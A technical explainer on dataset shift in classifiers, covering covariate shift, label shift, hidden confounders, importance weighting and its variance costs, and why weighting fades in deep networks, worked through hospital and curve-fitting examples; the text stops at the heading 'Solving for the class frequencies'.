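# Covariate shift, label shift and hidden confounding in classifiers used in new settings

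## The two standard assumptions about how data change

A classifier is a program that takes a description of a case (the input, x) and returns a label y, usually with a probability. Developers train it on labeled examples. For instance, a bank trains a fraud detector on past transactions, and a hospital trains a diagnostic model on past patients. The usual statistical guarantees cover new cases from the same population as the examples, but the classifier is often used in another place or years later, when the population is different. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found six names in the literature for any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and labels in training and in use, and proposed calling it "dataset shift" instead.

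*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a severe case of distribution shift. A startup was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men seldom give blood samples, so the startup took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could tell the patients from the students almost perfectly, but it could do so by age, hormone levels, diet and many other differences unrelated to the disease.

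The source is the setting with labelled training data, and the target is the setting where the classifier is used. We write p for the source distribution and q for the target distribution.

### What unlabelled records leave open

*Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) opens with the example of a team that has trained a diagnostic model at hospital P and wants to use it at hospital Q. The team has patient records and diagnoses from P, but only records from Q. It can therefore estimate the full distribution p(x, y) of records and diagnoses at P, but only the distribution of records, q(x), at Q. It needs q(y|x), the probability that a patient at Q with record x has the disease.

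Suppose each patient's record contains only one test result. Of 1,000 patients at P, 200 are sick. The test is positive for 160 of the sick and 40 of the 800 healthy, so at P the chance of disease is 80% after a positive test and 5% after a negative one. At Q, half of all patients test positive, compared with 20% at P. The three right-hand columns below show invented populations that would each produce Q's 50% positive rate.

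| Patients per 1,000 | Hospital P | Q, version A | Q, version B | Q, version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, test positive | 160 | 400 | 480 | 100 |
| Healthy, test positive | 40 | 100 | 20 | 400 |
| Sick, test negative | 40 | 25 | 120 | 475 |
| Healthy, test negative | 760 | 475 | 380 | 25 |

In version A a negative test still means a 5% chance of disease. In version B it means a 24% chance, which might well change what a doctor does next. In version C the test's meaning has reversed, and a negative result means a 95% chance. More unlabelled records from Q won't help the team choose between the three versions, because all three give the same q(x). Dive into Deep Learning gives a more extreme example, in which every cat becomes a dog and vice versa while the images stay the same, so the unlabelled data look exactly as they would if nothing had changed. Tasche (2023) makes the general point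 that joint distributions that match the observed inputs equally well are indistinguishable, so the problem has no definite answer until someone restricts which joint distributions are allowed.

Version C is perverse, and few people would worry about it. Versions A and B are the serious candidates, and each follows from one of the two restrictions that most of the literature uses.

### Covariate shift and label shift

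Any joint distribution splits into two factors, in two ways:

p(x,y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

In the hospital example, the first split multiplies the frequency of each kind of record by the probability of disease given that record. The second multiplies the frequency of the disease by the distribution of records among the sick and among the healthy. Each standard assumption lets the first factor of one split change and holds the second fixed.

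- **Covariate shift:** the distribution of inputs changes and the distribution of the label given the input does not, so q(y|x) = p(y|x). ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable.) Version A is a covariate shift.
- **Label shift:** the class frequencies change and the distribution of inputs within each class does not, so q(x|y) = p(x|y). Older papers call it prior probability shift. Version B is a label shift.

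Either assumption is enough to determine q(y|x). Under covariate shift, it is the same as at P. Under label shift, the team can calculate it. If 80% of the sick and 5% of the healthy test positive at Q, as they do at P, then a total of 50% positives means that 60% are sick, and Bayes' rule gives q(y|x). Under covariate shift, the sick share would be 42.5%. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, remarks that estimates under the two assumptions tend to differ conspicuously, and that without target labels nobody can know beforehand which of the two shifts, "or something in between", has occurred.

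A single quantity makes the comparison easier. The joint ratio

r(x,y) = q(x,y) / p(x,y)

measures how much more common an input-label pair is in the target than in the source. Dividing the two splits of q by those of p gives

r(x,y) = [q(x)/p(x)] · [q(y|x)/p(y|x)] = [q(y)/p(y)] · [q(x|y)/p(x|y)]

Under covariate shift the second bracket equals 1, which leaves r(x,y) = q(x)/p(x), a function of x alone. In version A the ratio is 2.5 for every patient who tests positive and 0.625 for every patient who tests negative, whether sick or healthy. Under label shift the last bracket equals 1, which leaves r(x,y) = q(y)/p(y), a function of y alone. In version B the ratio is 3 for the sick and 0.5 for the healthy, whatever the test result. In version C the ratio is different in each of the four cells, ranging from about 0.03 to nearly 12.

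The reverse also holds. If r(x,y) = h(x) for some function h, then q(x,y) = h(x)p(x,y). Summing over y gives q(x) = h(x)p(x), and dividing the first equation by the second gives q(y|x) = p(y|x), which is covariate shift. Swapping x and y proves the same for label shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) proves both directions in a form that covers numerical labels as well as classes.

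The ratio only makes sense if whatever occurs in the target also occurs in the source, a condition known as overlap. If Q includes patients from a children's ward and P does not, p is zero for those patients and no finite ratio exists. Tasche calls the condition "rather a strong assumption", and researchers have done a good deal of work on adaptation without it.

A compromise is to let the ratio be a product h(x)g(y) of one function of the input and one of the label. This "factorizable joint shift" includes both standard assumptions as special cases, and Tasche shows that every such shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. But Tasche also found that without target labels or further assumptions, the inputs no longer determine the shift uniquely.

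The last term is concept shift, which here means any change in the label's distribution given the input, so that q(y|x) differs from p(y|x). Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of names for soft drinks, which differ across the United States. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the term for problems where one factor changes and the other stays fixed, so when inputs cause labels, p(x) must stay the same. They also found one paper that defines covariate shift as a change in p(y|x), the opposite of the usual meaning. Under the broader definition used here, a label shift is normally also a concept shift. In version B, for example, the chance of disease after a positive test rises from 80% to 96%.

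### Why both assumptions cannot hold at once

Someone might hope to hedge by assuming both. This fails, except in a special case, and the proof is short.

If both assumptions hold, r depends on x alone and also on y alone. The possible pairs form a grid with a row for each input and a column for each label, and the support is the set of cells where p(x,y) is above zero. Any two cells of the support in the same row or the same column must have the same ratio, because they share an x or a y. The ratio is therefore constant on each connected part of the support, where cells are connected if a chain of cells in the support links them and each step stays in a row or a column. In the hospital table all four cells are occupied and connected, so r is a single number c. The probabilities in p and in q each sum to 1, so c = 1 and q = p, which means there was no shift.

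The exception arises when the support is disconnected. If the test were perfect, every sick patient would test positive and every healthy one negative. Only two cells would remain, and because they share neither a row nor a column, the ratio could be 3 in one and 0.5 in the other. The disease would then be three times as common, but the test would behave as before within each class and every patient who tested positive would be sick at both hospitals, so both assumptions would hold. With two classes, this happens only if the input separates them without error. With three or more, it is enough for the input to separate one group of classes from the others without error, and then only the balance between the groups can change.

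Statisticians know this argument as the intersection property of conditional independence. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (Boege, 2025) states it for three discrete variables A, X and Y. If A is independent of X given Y, and independent of Y given X, then A is independent of the pair, provided that the graph linking values of X and Y that occur together is connected. Let A be the hospital a patient comes from. The first premise is then label shift, the second is covariate shift, and the conclusion is that X and Y have the same joint distribution at both hospitals. The row-and-column reasoning also appears in an information theory paper, *A short proof of the Gács–Körner theorem* (2023). For continuous measurements, *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (Peters, 2014) proves that a similar condition, that lines parallel to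 the axes connect the pieces of the support, is necessary and sufficient.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that the usual definitions let the same change count as both covariate shift and label shift, unless they also require p(x|y) to change under covariate shift.

Real inputs rarely separate classes perfectly, but when they come close, mistaking one shift for the other has little effect on most predictions. For example, if the share of patients who are sick rises from 20% to 60% and p(x|y) stays fixed, every patient's odds of disease are multiplied by six. A 99.99% chance of disease becomes 99.998%, while a 5% chance becomes 24%. The choice of assumption therefore matters mainly for ambiguous cases, which are common in medicine.

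### Causes, effects and the direction of prediction

Unlabelled data cannot show which assumption holds, so choosing between them requires outside knowledge, usually about what causes what. Storkey (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, linked each common type of shift to a causal model. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, presented the idea in the form most people now cite.

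They start from the assumption that the mechanism turning causes into effects is "independent" of the distribution of the causes. The probability of the effect given the cause carries no information about how common each cause is, and if one changes, there is no reason to expect the other to change with it. When a model predicts from a DNA sequence how a cell splices its genetic transcripts, the input causes the label. Genomes differ between species, but the splicing machinery is plausibly much the same, so p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. This is called covariate shift. In handwriting recognition, the label causes the input, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. Label shift occurs when the frequency of 7s, p(y), changes but the way people draw them, p(x|y), does not.

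Schölkopf and colleagues also tested this indirectly. If p(x) carries no information about p(y|x) when inputs cause labels, then extra unlabelled inputs should not improve predictions in that case, though they might when labels cause inputs. They sorted data sets from published studies by causal direction and compared the results. Among the regression problems (where the label is a number), unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven sets whose label was a cause of some inputs (p = 0.0156), but usually helped little in nine sets where the inputs were causes (p = 0.6523). These results fit the hypothesis but support it only weakly. The researchers sorted the data by their own judgement, 0.0156 is the smallest p-value that a two-sided test of this kind can give with seven data sets, and failing to find an effect in nine sets is weak evidence that none exists.

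A more basic limit is that the independence of mechanism and input does not guarantee that the mechanism stays the same. If the patients at Q differ, the principle gives the team no reason to infer that the link between record and disease has changed as well. But the link may still differ, for example because Q uses a different treatment protocol. The causal reading is a good default for picking an assumption, which is also how Tasche presents it, but it cannot confirm that the assumption holds.

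Covariate shift, the default assumption, can be an awkward fit for diagnosis. Moreno-Torres and colleagues class diagnosis as a problem where the label causes the inputs, since diseases cause symptoms, and they class credit card fraud the other way round. They write the causal direction into their definitions, so that covariate shift can occur only where inputs cause labels. But a hospital record includes smoking and age as well as fever and blood counts, and smoking causes disease. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) deals with such mixtures of cause features and effect features. For covariate shift to hold there, the change of setting must not act directly on the effects. A different blood analyser at Q would violate this condition, because the same reading would then mean something else. The paper also observes that covariate shift, which many people treat as the neutral choice, is untestable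 and has causal assumptions built in. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021), a study of language tasks, argues that methods based on covariate shift should work when predicting effects from causes, but not necessarily when predicting causes from effects.

### Three graphs

A third possibility is that an unobserved variable influences both input and label. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen, but Alabdulmohsin and colleagues allow for it. Let U be an unrecorded variable, such as a patient's income, whose distribution differs between P and Q. Three diagrams show the cases, with arrows for causal influence.

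In the first graph, the arrows run from U to X and from X to Y. Income (U) affects the record (X), and the record's contents affect the disease (Y). U affects Y only through X, so once X is known, U adds no information about Y, and p(y|x) is the same at both hospitals. This is covariate shift. In the second graph, the arrows run from U to Y and from Y to X. Income affects who falls ill, and illness produces the record. Once Y is known, U adds no information about X, so p(x|y) is the same at both hospitals. This is label shift. Both results hold even when U is hidden.

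In the third, U has arrows to both X and Y, which makes it a hidden confounder. X and Y may also influence each other. A record with few past visits may mean that a rich patient is healthy but that a poor patient never got an appointment. If Q has more poor patients than P, the same sparse record goes with a higher risk of disease, so q(y|x) differs from p(y|x). Sparse records are also more common among the sick at Q than at P, so q(x|y) differs from p(x|y). Neither assumption holds, and in general r depends on both x and y. But poor patients at Q are still like poor patients at P. A change in the distribution of U that leaves everything conditional on U the same is called a latent shift.

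Ten years earlier, Moreno-Torres and colleagues had mentioned changes in both factors only for completeness. They thought such shifts were rarer than the standard ones and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve".

### Adapting to a known target, or preparing for an unknown one

So far the team has had unlabelled records from Q. Using them to fit the model to Q is called adaptation. Sometimes the developer has no such records because it is selling the model to hospitals it has never seen. It must then train one model and hope that it works everywhere, which is called generalization to an unseen setting. Methods for this usually need data from several environments, such as a dozen hospitals, to find what the environments have in common. An adapted model can use a relation that holds only in Q, but a model built for every hospital may have to ignore that relation.

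### Measuring performance

Four measures recur in the evidence, and the hospital example is small enough to compute them all by hand. The classifier in this example reports the true chances of disease at P, which are 80% after a positive test and 5% after a negative one. It predicts disease when the reported chance is above 50%.

- **Accuracy** is the share of cases in which the predicted label is right.
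- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5.
- **Calibration** is agreement between reported probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the patients who get 80%, 80% should be sick.
- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** condenses this into one number. Sort the cases into bins by reported probability, take the absolute gap in each bin between the average reported probability and the observed frequency, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases.

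| | Hospital P | Q under covariate shift | Q under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 87.5% | 86% |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.884 | 0.875 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.175 |

Accuracy falls in both versions of Q because both contain more doubtful cases. No other classifier using the same test could do better in either, so a drop in accuracy does not prove that something is wrong with the model.

AUROC depends only on how scores are distributed within the sick and within the healthy, so label shift cannot change it, though it can badly distort the predicted probabilities. Covariate shift can change AUROC, but a classifier that reports the exact p(y|x) stays calibrated under it. Real classifiers only approximate p(y|x), and Schölkopf and colleagues warn that a model fitted to finite data may perform well where source inputs are common but poorly where target inputs are common, even if p(y|x)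 never changes.

ECE depends on the choice of bins, and overestimates and underestimates can cancel out within a wide bin. A low ECE also doesn't make a model useful. At hospital P, a model that gave every patient a 20% chance of disease would have an ECE of zero, an accuracy of 80% and an AUROC of 0.5.

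## The view that only the inputs change

The covariate shift assumption is easiest to defend when people produce the labels by looking at the inputs. An annotator who labels a photograph "dog" has only the photograph and the labelling instructions. Where the photograph was taken, and with what camera, can affect the label only if it shows in the picture. So as long as annotators everywhere follow the same instructions, p(y|x) stays the same however much the mix of photographs changes. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of ImageNet-ES, an image collection in which the surroundings and camera sensor vary but the object categories don't. The argument also applies to moderators who use one rulebook for posts from different countries.

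The assumption that only the inputs change can also hold when the source is a selected part of the target. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, mention credit scoring, where a bank has some record of defaults among the customers it lent to and none for the applicants it turned away. If the bank decided from the application form alone, then among people with identical forms its decision was unrelated to who would repay, and p(y|x) is the same for accepted applicants as for all applicants. An analyst can check this by examining the bank's procedure. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) points out that two classical problems in statistics have the same structure: missing data, when the chance that a value is missing depends only on recorded variables, and causal inference, when recorded variables account for who received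 a treatment. A good deal of survey research and epidemiology relies on assumptions of this kind, so rejecting covariate shift altogether would mean rejecting that work too.

Both arguments hold only if x contains everything that the annotator or the loan officer used. A radiologist who reads a scan with the patient's notes open has information that a classifier trained on scans lacks, and the notes may differ between hospitals. Recording more variables helps, but it also makes it harder to find source cases that resemble the target ones.

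### Importance weighting

Even if p(y|x) never changes, a model that only approximates it may do badly on inputs that are rare in the source and common in the target. In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed multiplying each training example's loss by

w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

which is what the joint ratio r(x,y) becomes under covariate shift. This method is importance weighting, and its justification takes four lines. Let ℓ(x,y) be the model's loss on one example, and sum over all inputs and labels:

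E_q[ℓ] = Σ q(x) q(y|x) ℓ(x,y)

= Σ q(x) p(y|x) ℓ(x,y)

= Σ [q(x)/p(x)] p(x) p(y|x) ℓ(x,y)

= E_p[w(x) ℓ(x,y)]

The second line assumes covariate shift. The third multiplies and divides by p(x), which requires overlap. A weighted average of the loss over labelled source data therefore equals the average loss in the target, which has no labels. If a hidden confounder changes p(y|x), the second line is false and this equality no longer holds in general.

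### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose the input is 0, 1 or 2, and the quantity to predict is y = x². These inputs have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the source and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the target, so the weights are 1/6, 1 and 6. Someone fits a straight line by least squares. This is the wrong kind of model because no straight line passes through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4).

| Model | Mean squared error in source | Mean squared error in target |
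|---|---|---|
| Line fitted without weights: y = −0.13 + 1.67x | 0.160 | 0.471 |
| Line fitted with weights: y = −0.80 + 2.33x | 0.471 | 0.160 |
| Quadratic: y = x² | 0 | 0 |

The unweighted line is close at x = 0, where most source examples are, but predicts 3.2 instead of 4 at x = 2. The weighted line predicts 3.87 there but does badly at x = 0, a point that hardly matters in the target. A quadratic model gets all three points right with or without weighting.

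The weights are also useful for evaluating a model, even one trained without them. The unweighted line has an error of 0.160 on held-out source data, but weighting those same errors by 1/6, 1 and 6 gives 0.471, the true target error. Researchers use this method, called importance-weighted cross-validation, to choose between models.

### Estimating the weights

In practice nobody knows p(x) or q(x), so the developer has to estimate the weights from two sets of unlabelled inputs. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2008), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, warn that estimating each density and dividing one by the other tends to perform poorly, because estimating a density is itself hard. Division makes the problem worse, since a small error in a small p(x) produces a large error in the weight. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026),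 in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, list three families of methods that avoid estimating the two densities separately.

The simplest way to estimate the weight w(x) is to train a second classifier to tell target inputs from source inputs. It is trained on the pooled inputs, each marked with its origin, and gives c(x), the probability that input x came from the target. With equal numbers from each setting, Bayes' rule gives w(x) = c(x)/(1 − c(x)). With unequal numbers, the weight is this ratio times the number of source inputs divided by the number of target inputs. In the example, six of every seven pooled inputs with x = 2 come from the target, so c(2) = 6/7 and w(2) = 6.

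Kernel mean matching skips the classifier and looks for weights that make the source resemble the target on average. Choose a list of features φ(x), and find non-negative weights β₁, …, βₙ for the n source inputs that minimize the distance between two averages, where m is the number of target inputs:

‖ (1/n) Σ βᵢ φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ φ(x′ⱼ) ‖²

Here xᵢ are source inputs and x′ⱼ are target inputs. A kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, lets a computer match the weighted source and target averages of infinitely many features without listing them. In the example, three features are enough. The weighted source must have total probability 1, an average x of 1.5 and an average x² of 2.7. Only the weights 1/6, 1 and 6 meet all three conditions.

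Direct ratio fitting treats the weight as a function to learn, usually a sum of bumps centred on some of the inputs. The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP), which Sugiyama and colleagues introduced, starts from the fact that ŵ(x)p(x) ought to be the target's density if ŵ is right. It therefore picks the ŵ that makes the observed target inputs most probable. This means maximizing the average of log ŵ(x) over target inputs, while keeping the average of ŵ(x) over source inputs equal to 1. A least-squares version minimizes the average squared gap between ŵ and the true w. That sounds impossible when w is unknown, but expanding the square gives

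E_p[(ŵ − w)²] = E_p[ŵ²] − 2E_q[ŵ] + constant,

because E_p[ŵw] = E_q[ŵ] by the weighting identity. Both remaining averages need only unlabelled inputs.

Shalizi (2012), in *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, points out that w is itself a probability density relative to p, so estimating it is as hard as estimating any other density, which is very hard when the inputs have many dimensions.

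### The cost in variance

Even perfect weights have a price. In the line example, the one source example in ten with x = 2 carries 60% of the total weight, so the fit depends mostly on a small part of the data. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, roughly

n / E_p[w²].

Here E_p[w²] = 0.6 × 1/36 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 36 ≈ 3.92, so 1,000 weighted examples are about as informative as 255 examples from the target.

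Cortes and colleagues showed how this quantity enters a guarantee. Take a loss between 0 and 1, known weights that never exceed M, and a model fixed before anyone looks at the n source examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

target error ≤ weighted source error + 2M ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 E_p[w²] ln(1/δ)/n).

With 1,000 examples, the weights above and δ = 0.05, the two extra terms come to 0.165, compared with 0.079 without any shift, so the shift roughly doubles the uncertainty. When the developer picks the best of several models, the guarantee loosens with the logarithm of the number of models. Cortes and colleagues also proved a lower bound that grows with E_p[w²], so a better proof could not remove the dependence on this quantity.

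Shalizi calls the assumption of a maximum weight "so incredibly restrictive as to be useless". Two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and means of 0 and 0.05 are almost identical, but the ratio between them exceeds any limit far enough out in the tail. Almost no data fall where the weights are huge, however, and E_p[w²] is only 1.0025. Cortes and colleagues also showed that, even without a maximum weight, the weighted error converges to the target error as long as E_p[w²] is finite, though the bound in their simplest guarantee shrinks more slowly, at a rate of n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2).

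Weighting can fail badly when E_p[w²] is infinite. If the source and target distributions are both normal, this happens when the source's standard deviation is about 0.71 times the target's or less. Cortes and colleagues tested ratios above and below this threshold on a two-dimensional classification task. The importance-weighted classifier learned quickly at a ratio of 0.75, but at 0.3 its error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples.

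High-dimensional inputs make large weights more likely. If a bell curve moves by s standard deviations, E_p[w²] is e^(s²), and for independent measurements these factors multiply. If each of 20 independent measurements moves by half a standard deviation, a modest change, E_p[w²] reaches about 148, and 1,000 examples are worth about seven. This happens even if 19 of the measurements are unrelated to the label. If the developer knew which one mattered and weighted by that alone, the same data would be worth about 780 examples.

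Jiao and colleagues built a method on this idea. It learns a short summary of the input that keeps what predicts the label, estimates the weights for the summary, and then trains the weighted model. It had the highest average accuracy of the four variants they compared across six synthetic and real data sets. But the summary may drop something relevant, and then the label's distribution given the summary can differ between source and target even though p(y|x) does not.

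Other remedies accept some bias in exchange for steadier results. Many practitioners cap the largest weights, but in the experiment by Cortes and colleagues, capping made no difference until it reached the largest 1% of the weights, and then performance got worse. Replacing each weight with the average of similar-sized weights worked better. Another option is to raise every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no weighting and 1 means full weighting. In the line example, λ = 1/2 gives a target error of 0.216, compared with 0.471 for no weighting and 0.160 for full weighting, and the effective sample is 62% instead of the 26% left by full weighting. Zhang and colleagues fit models for a range of powers and average the predictions, using the data to choose the mixture. In their tests, this often beat the usual rules for picking a single power.

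### When the source has no such cases

A bank that never lends to people without a fixed address has no repayment records for them. Overlap fails for these applicants, so the weighted average omits them without any warning.

The problem gets worse if the source contains only x = 0 and x = 1 and the target stays the same. The line y = x fits the source perfectly, so its source error is zero under any weights. But it predicts 2 instead of 4 for the 60% of target cases with x = 2, which gives a target error of at least 2.4. A quadratic model no longer helps, because y = x + cx(x − 1) passes through both source points for every value of c. Choosing the right c requires some prior knowledge of the curve's shape.

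If the classifier used to estimate weights gives some inputs a probability near 1 of coming from the target, the source has few or no cases like them. No estimator can supply the missing labels, so the bank would have to lend to a few such applicants and see whether they repay, or restrict the model to applicants like those it has lent to before.

### Whether a correct model needs weights

The quadratic in the line example needed no weights, and neither does any other model that can represent the true p(y|x). *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short proof. Suppose a family of models contains the true p(y|x), at parameter value θ*. At every input x, θ* minimizes the expected log loss, because any other value adds a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. So θ* also minimizes the average loss over any mix of inputs. Training on the source and training on the target therefore have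 the same optimum, and weighting only adds noise.

Shimodaira had already shown that with very large samples, unweighted maximum likelihood is the best of all the weighted versions when the model is correct. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended this to finite samples and to every possible method. They proved that the excess target loss of plain maximum likelihood is at most a constant times

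Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) · log(d/δ) / n,

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, once n is large enough. Here d is the number of parameters, I_S is the Fisher information of the source (how precisely source data determine the parameters) and I_T is that of the target (how much errors in the parameters matter there). Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. They also proved that no method can beat the rate Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

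If the truth in the three-input example were a straight line plus noise with variance 1, the unweighted fit would have an excess squared error of about 4.2/n in the target for large n. The weighted fit would have about 6.2/n, or 46% more, for no benefit. The difference is greater when the weights vary widely. If the source's standard deviation is 1 and the target's is 10, E_p[w²] is infinite and importance weighting is unworkable. For a correct one-parameter linear model, the result of Ge and colleagues still gives a finite excess loss of the order of 100/n, because the model needs only the slope, which the source determines.

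Weighted training does better than unweighted training when the model can't represent the true relationship between inputs and labels. Ge and colleagues showed that unweighted training can then converge to the wrong answer no matter how much data it gets, while weighted training finds the best available model if the weights are bounded. They also constructed a case in which no method beats weighting by more than a constant factor.

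The disagreement is about how often models are correct, not really about the mathematics. Ge and colleagues suggest that modern models are so large that they are "approximately" correct. This seems hasty, because their proofs also require the training loss to have a single minimum and the Fisher information to be invertible, and large neural networks normally violate both conditions. Ge and colleagues leave removing such conditions to future work. They also cite a 2023 result by Ma and colleagues that unweighted training is provably suboptimal for a broad class of kernel methods, which are flexible too. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* similarly reports a 2012 finding by Yu and Szepesvári that, for estimating a target average, methods based on kernel mean matching generally converge faster than fitting a regression on the source and applying it to the target.

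Newer work still distinguishes between correct and incorrect models. *High-Dimensional Importance-Weighted Information Criteria* (2025) shows that in regression with very many variables, an unweighted selection method is enough if the full model is correct and the shift is moderate. For incorrect models, it shows that Imori and Ing's earlier weighted method converges at the best possible rate. Zhang and colleagues' averaging method is meant to work without knowing whether the model is correct. Their mixture moves towards ordinary least squares as the sample grows if the linear model is correct, and otherwise performs as well in the limit as the best possible combination of the candidates.

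In small problems, failing to weight when it is needed does much more harm than weighting needlessly. With 1,000 examples, needless weighting adds about 0.002 to the squared error in the three-input example, while failing to weight the line that didn't fit the curve adds 0.311. With dozens of input variables and weights estimated from data, weighting can easily do more harm than leaving it out.

### Weights that fade during training

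Deep networks raise a different problem, because they can fit every training example. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a network to tell cats from dogs in small CIFAR-10 photographs, with 5,000 training images of each. They weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other, in either direction. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had mostly gone. Models trained with different class weights gave the same label to an average of 82% of test images, compared with 78% for models that differed only in their random starting point.

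Byrd and Lipton found the same fading in the language model BERT when it was trained to recognize paraphrases. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, and batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, each restored some of the effect of weighting. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Discarding examples from one class, instead of giving them a low weight, did change the predictions.

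A network that fits every example perfectly has no errors left for the example weights to trade off. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain the linear case. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as putting three copies of it in the data. If a line can separate the classes, long training under the usual loss leads to the line that stays as far as possible from the nearest points, and copies of a point don't move that line. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave the general theory. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved a similar result for squared loss, both for linear models with more parameters than examples and for very wide networks. Their proof also covers weights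 that change during training, as long as they settle at positive values. Regularization makes the weights matter only if it is strong enough to make the fit to the training data noticeably worse.

Wang and colleagues attribute the fading effect of weighting to the loss function. The margin z is how far an example lies on the correct side of the model's boundary, and the standard cross-entropy loss falls off exponentially as z grows. Multiplying e^(−z) by 6 has the same effect as reducing the margin by about 1.8, which stops mattering once margins are in the hundreds. If the loss instead falls off like 1/z, multiplying it by 6 is equivalent to dividing the margin by 6, which matters however large the margin is. Weighted networks trained with such a loss had up to 9% better test accuracy than networks trained with weighted cross-entropy.

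More recent studies have narrowed down when the effect of weighting fades. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied the common practice of freezing a large network and retraining only its last layer. That layer often has fewer parameters than there are examples, so it can't fit them all. Weighting then works, but the textbook weights are too small. For a class that makes up 20% of the data, the textbook weight is 4, while their formula (for squared loss and bell-shaped class distributions) gives 7 when there are five examples per parameter.

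Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied a simplified network and a small one trained on handwritten digits. The digit data had 100 examples of each of two digits and 10 of each of two others. Without re-weighting, the small network first learned to tell the common digits apart, and couldn't distinguish the rare ones from each other until step 183. With re-weighting, it learned all the distinctions at similar speeds and had made balanced progress by step 70. The simplified network ended at the same point with or without re-weighting.

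As of late 2026, Byrd and Lipton's finding holds for networks trained with standard losses until they fit all their training data, but it is a poor guide to networks trained in other ways. In their own paper, for example, BERT's predictions took more than 100 passes through the data to settle with the more extreme weights, whereas people normally fine-tune BERT for three or four.

Nearly all of these experiments weighted examples by class, which is the correction for label shift. The theory of Zhai and colleagues also applies to weights that depend on the input, so their effect should fade too. But input-based weights also have to be estimated, often in many dimensions, and class-weighting experiments do not measure how much this estimation reduces accuracy.

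## The view that only the class frequencies change

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) motivate label shift with an example in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. In August, a hospital trains a pneumonia detector on the past year's chest X-rays, and 0.1% of the patients in that data have pneumonia. For several months the detector flags about 0.1% of patients, but in January it flags 5%.

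The detector is the same as in August, so the patients must have changed, and the natural explanation is an outbreak. Pneumonia has become more common but looks the same on an X-ray, so q(x|y) = p(x|y). Covariate shift would mean that a patient with a given X-ray is no more likely to have pneumonia in January than in August, which is hard to believe for an ambiguous X-ray taken during an epidemic.

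The assumption is even more plausible when researchers set the class frequencies themselves. In a case-control study, they might recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease, although far fewer than half of the population has it. If they choose people at random within each group, p(x|y) matches the population by design and only p(y) differs. The blood-test startup described earlier did not meet this condition, because students are not a random sample of healthy older men.

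Label shift is also easier to correct than covariate shift. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues, 2019) points out that labels usually have far fewer dimensions than inputs. With two classes, only two ratios q(y)/p(y) need to be estimated, however many pixels an X-ray has. The overlap condition is also milder, requiring only that every class in the target also occurs in the source.

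### Updating the probabilities

Suppose for now that someone knows the new class frequencies q(y). Bayes' rule in each setting gives

p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y) and q(x|y) = q(y|x) q(x) / q(y).

Under label shift the two left-hand sides are equal, so

q(y|x) = [p(x)/q(x)] · [q(y)/p(y)] · p(y|x).

The first bracket is the same for every class. Nobody needs to know it, because the probabilities of all the classes must add up to 1. Writing w(y) for q(y)/p(y), the result is

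q(y|x) = w(y) p(y|x) / Σ w(y′) p(y′|x),

where the sum runs over all classes y′. In words, multiply each source probability by how much more common its class has become, then rescale.

Take a disease that affects 10% of patients in the source and 30% in the target. The weights are 0.30/0.10 = 3 for the sick and 0.70/0.90 = 0.78 for the healthy. A patient with a source probability of 0.50 now has

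(3 × 0.50) / (3 × 0.50 + 0.78 × 0.50) = 0.79.

The correction multiplies every patient's odds by about 3.9, which keeps their ranking the same. It does change decisions, because anyone with a source probability above 21% is now more likely to be sick than healthy. It also needs no retraining, so it avoids the problem that the effect of importance weights fades as a deep network trains.

### Solving for the class frequencies

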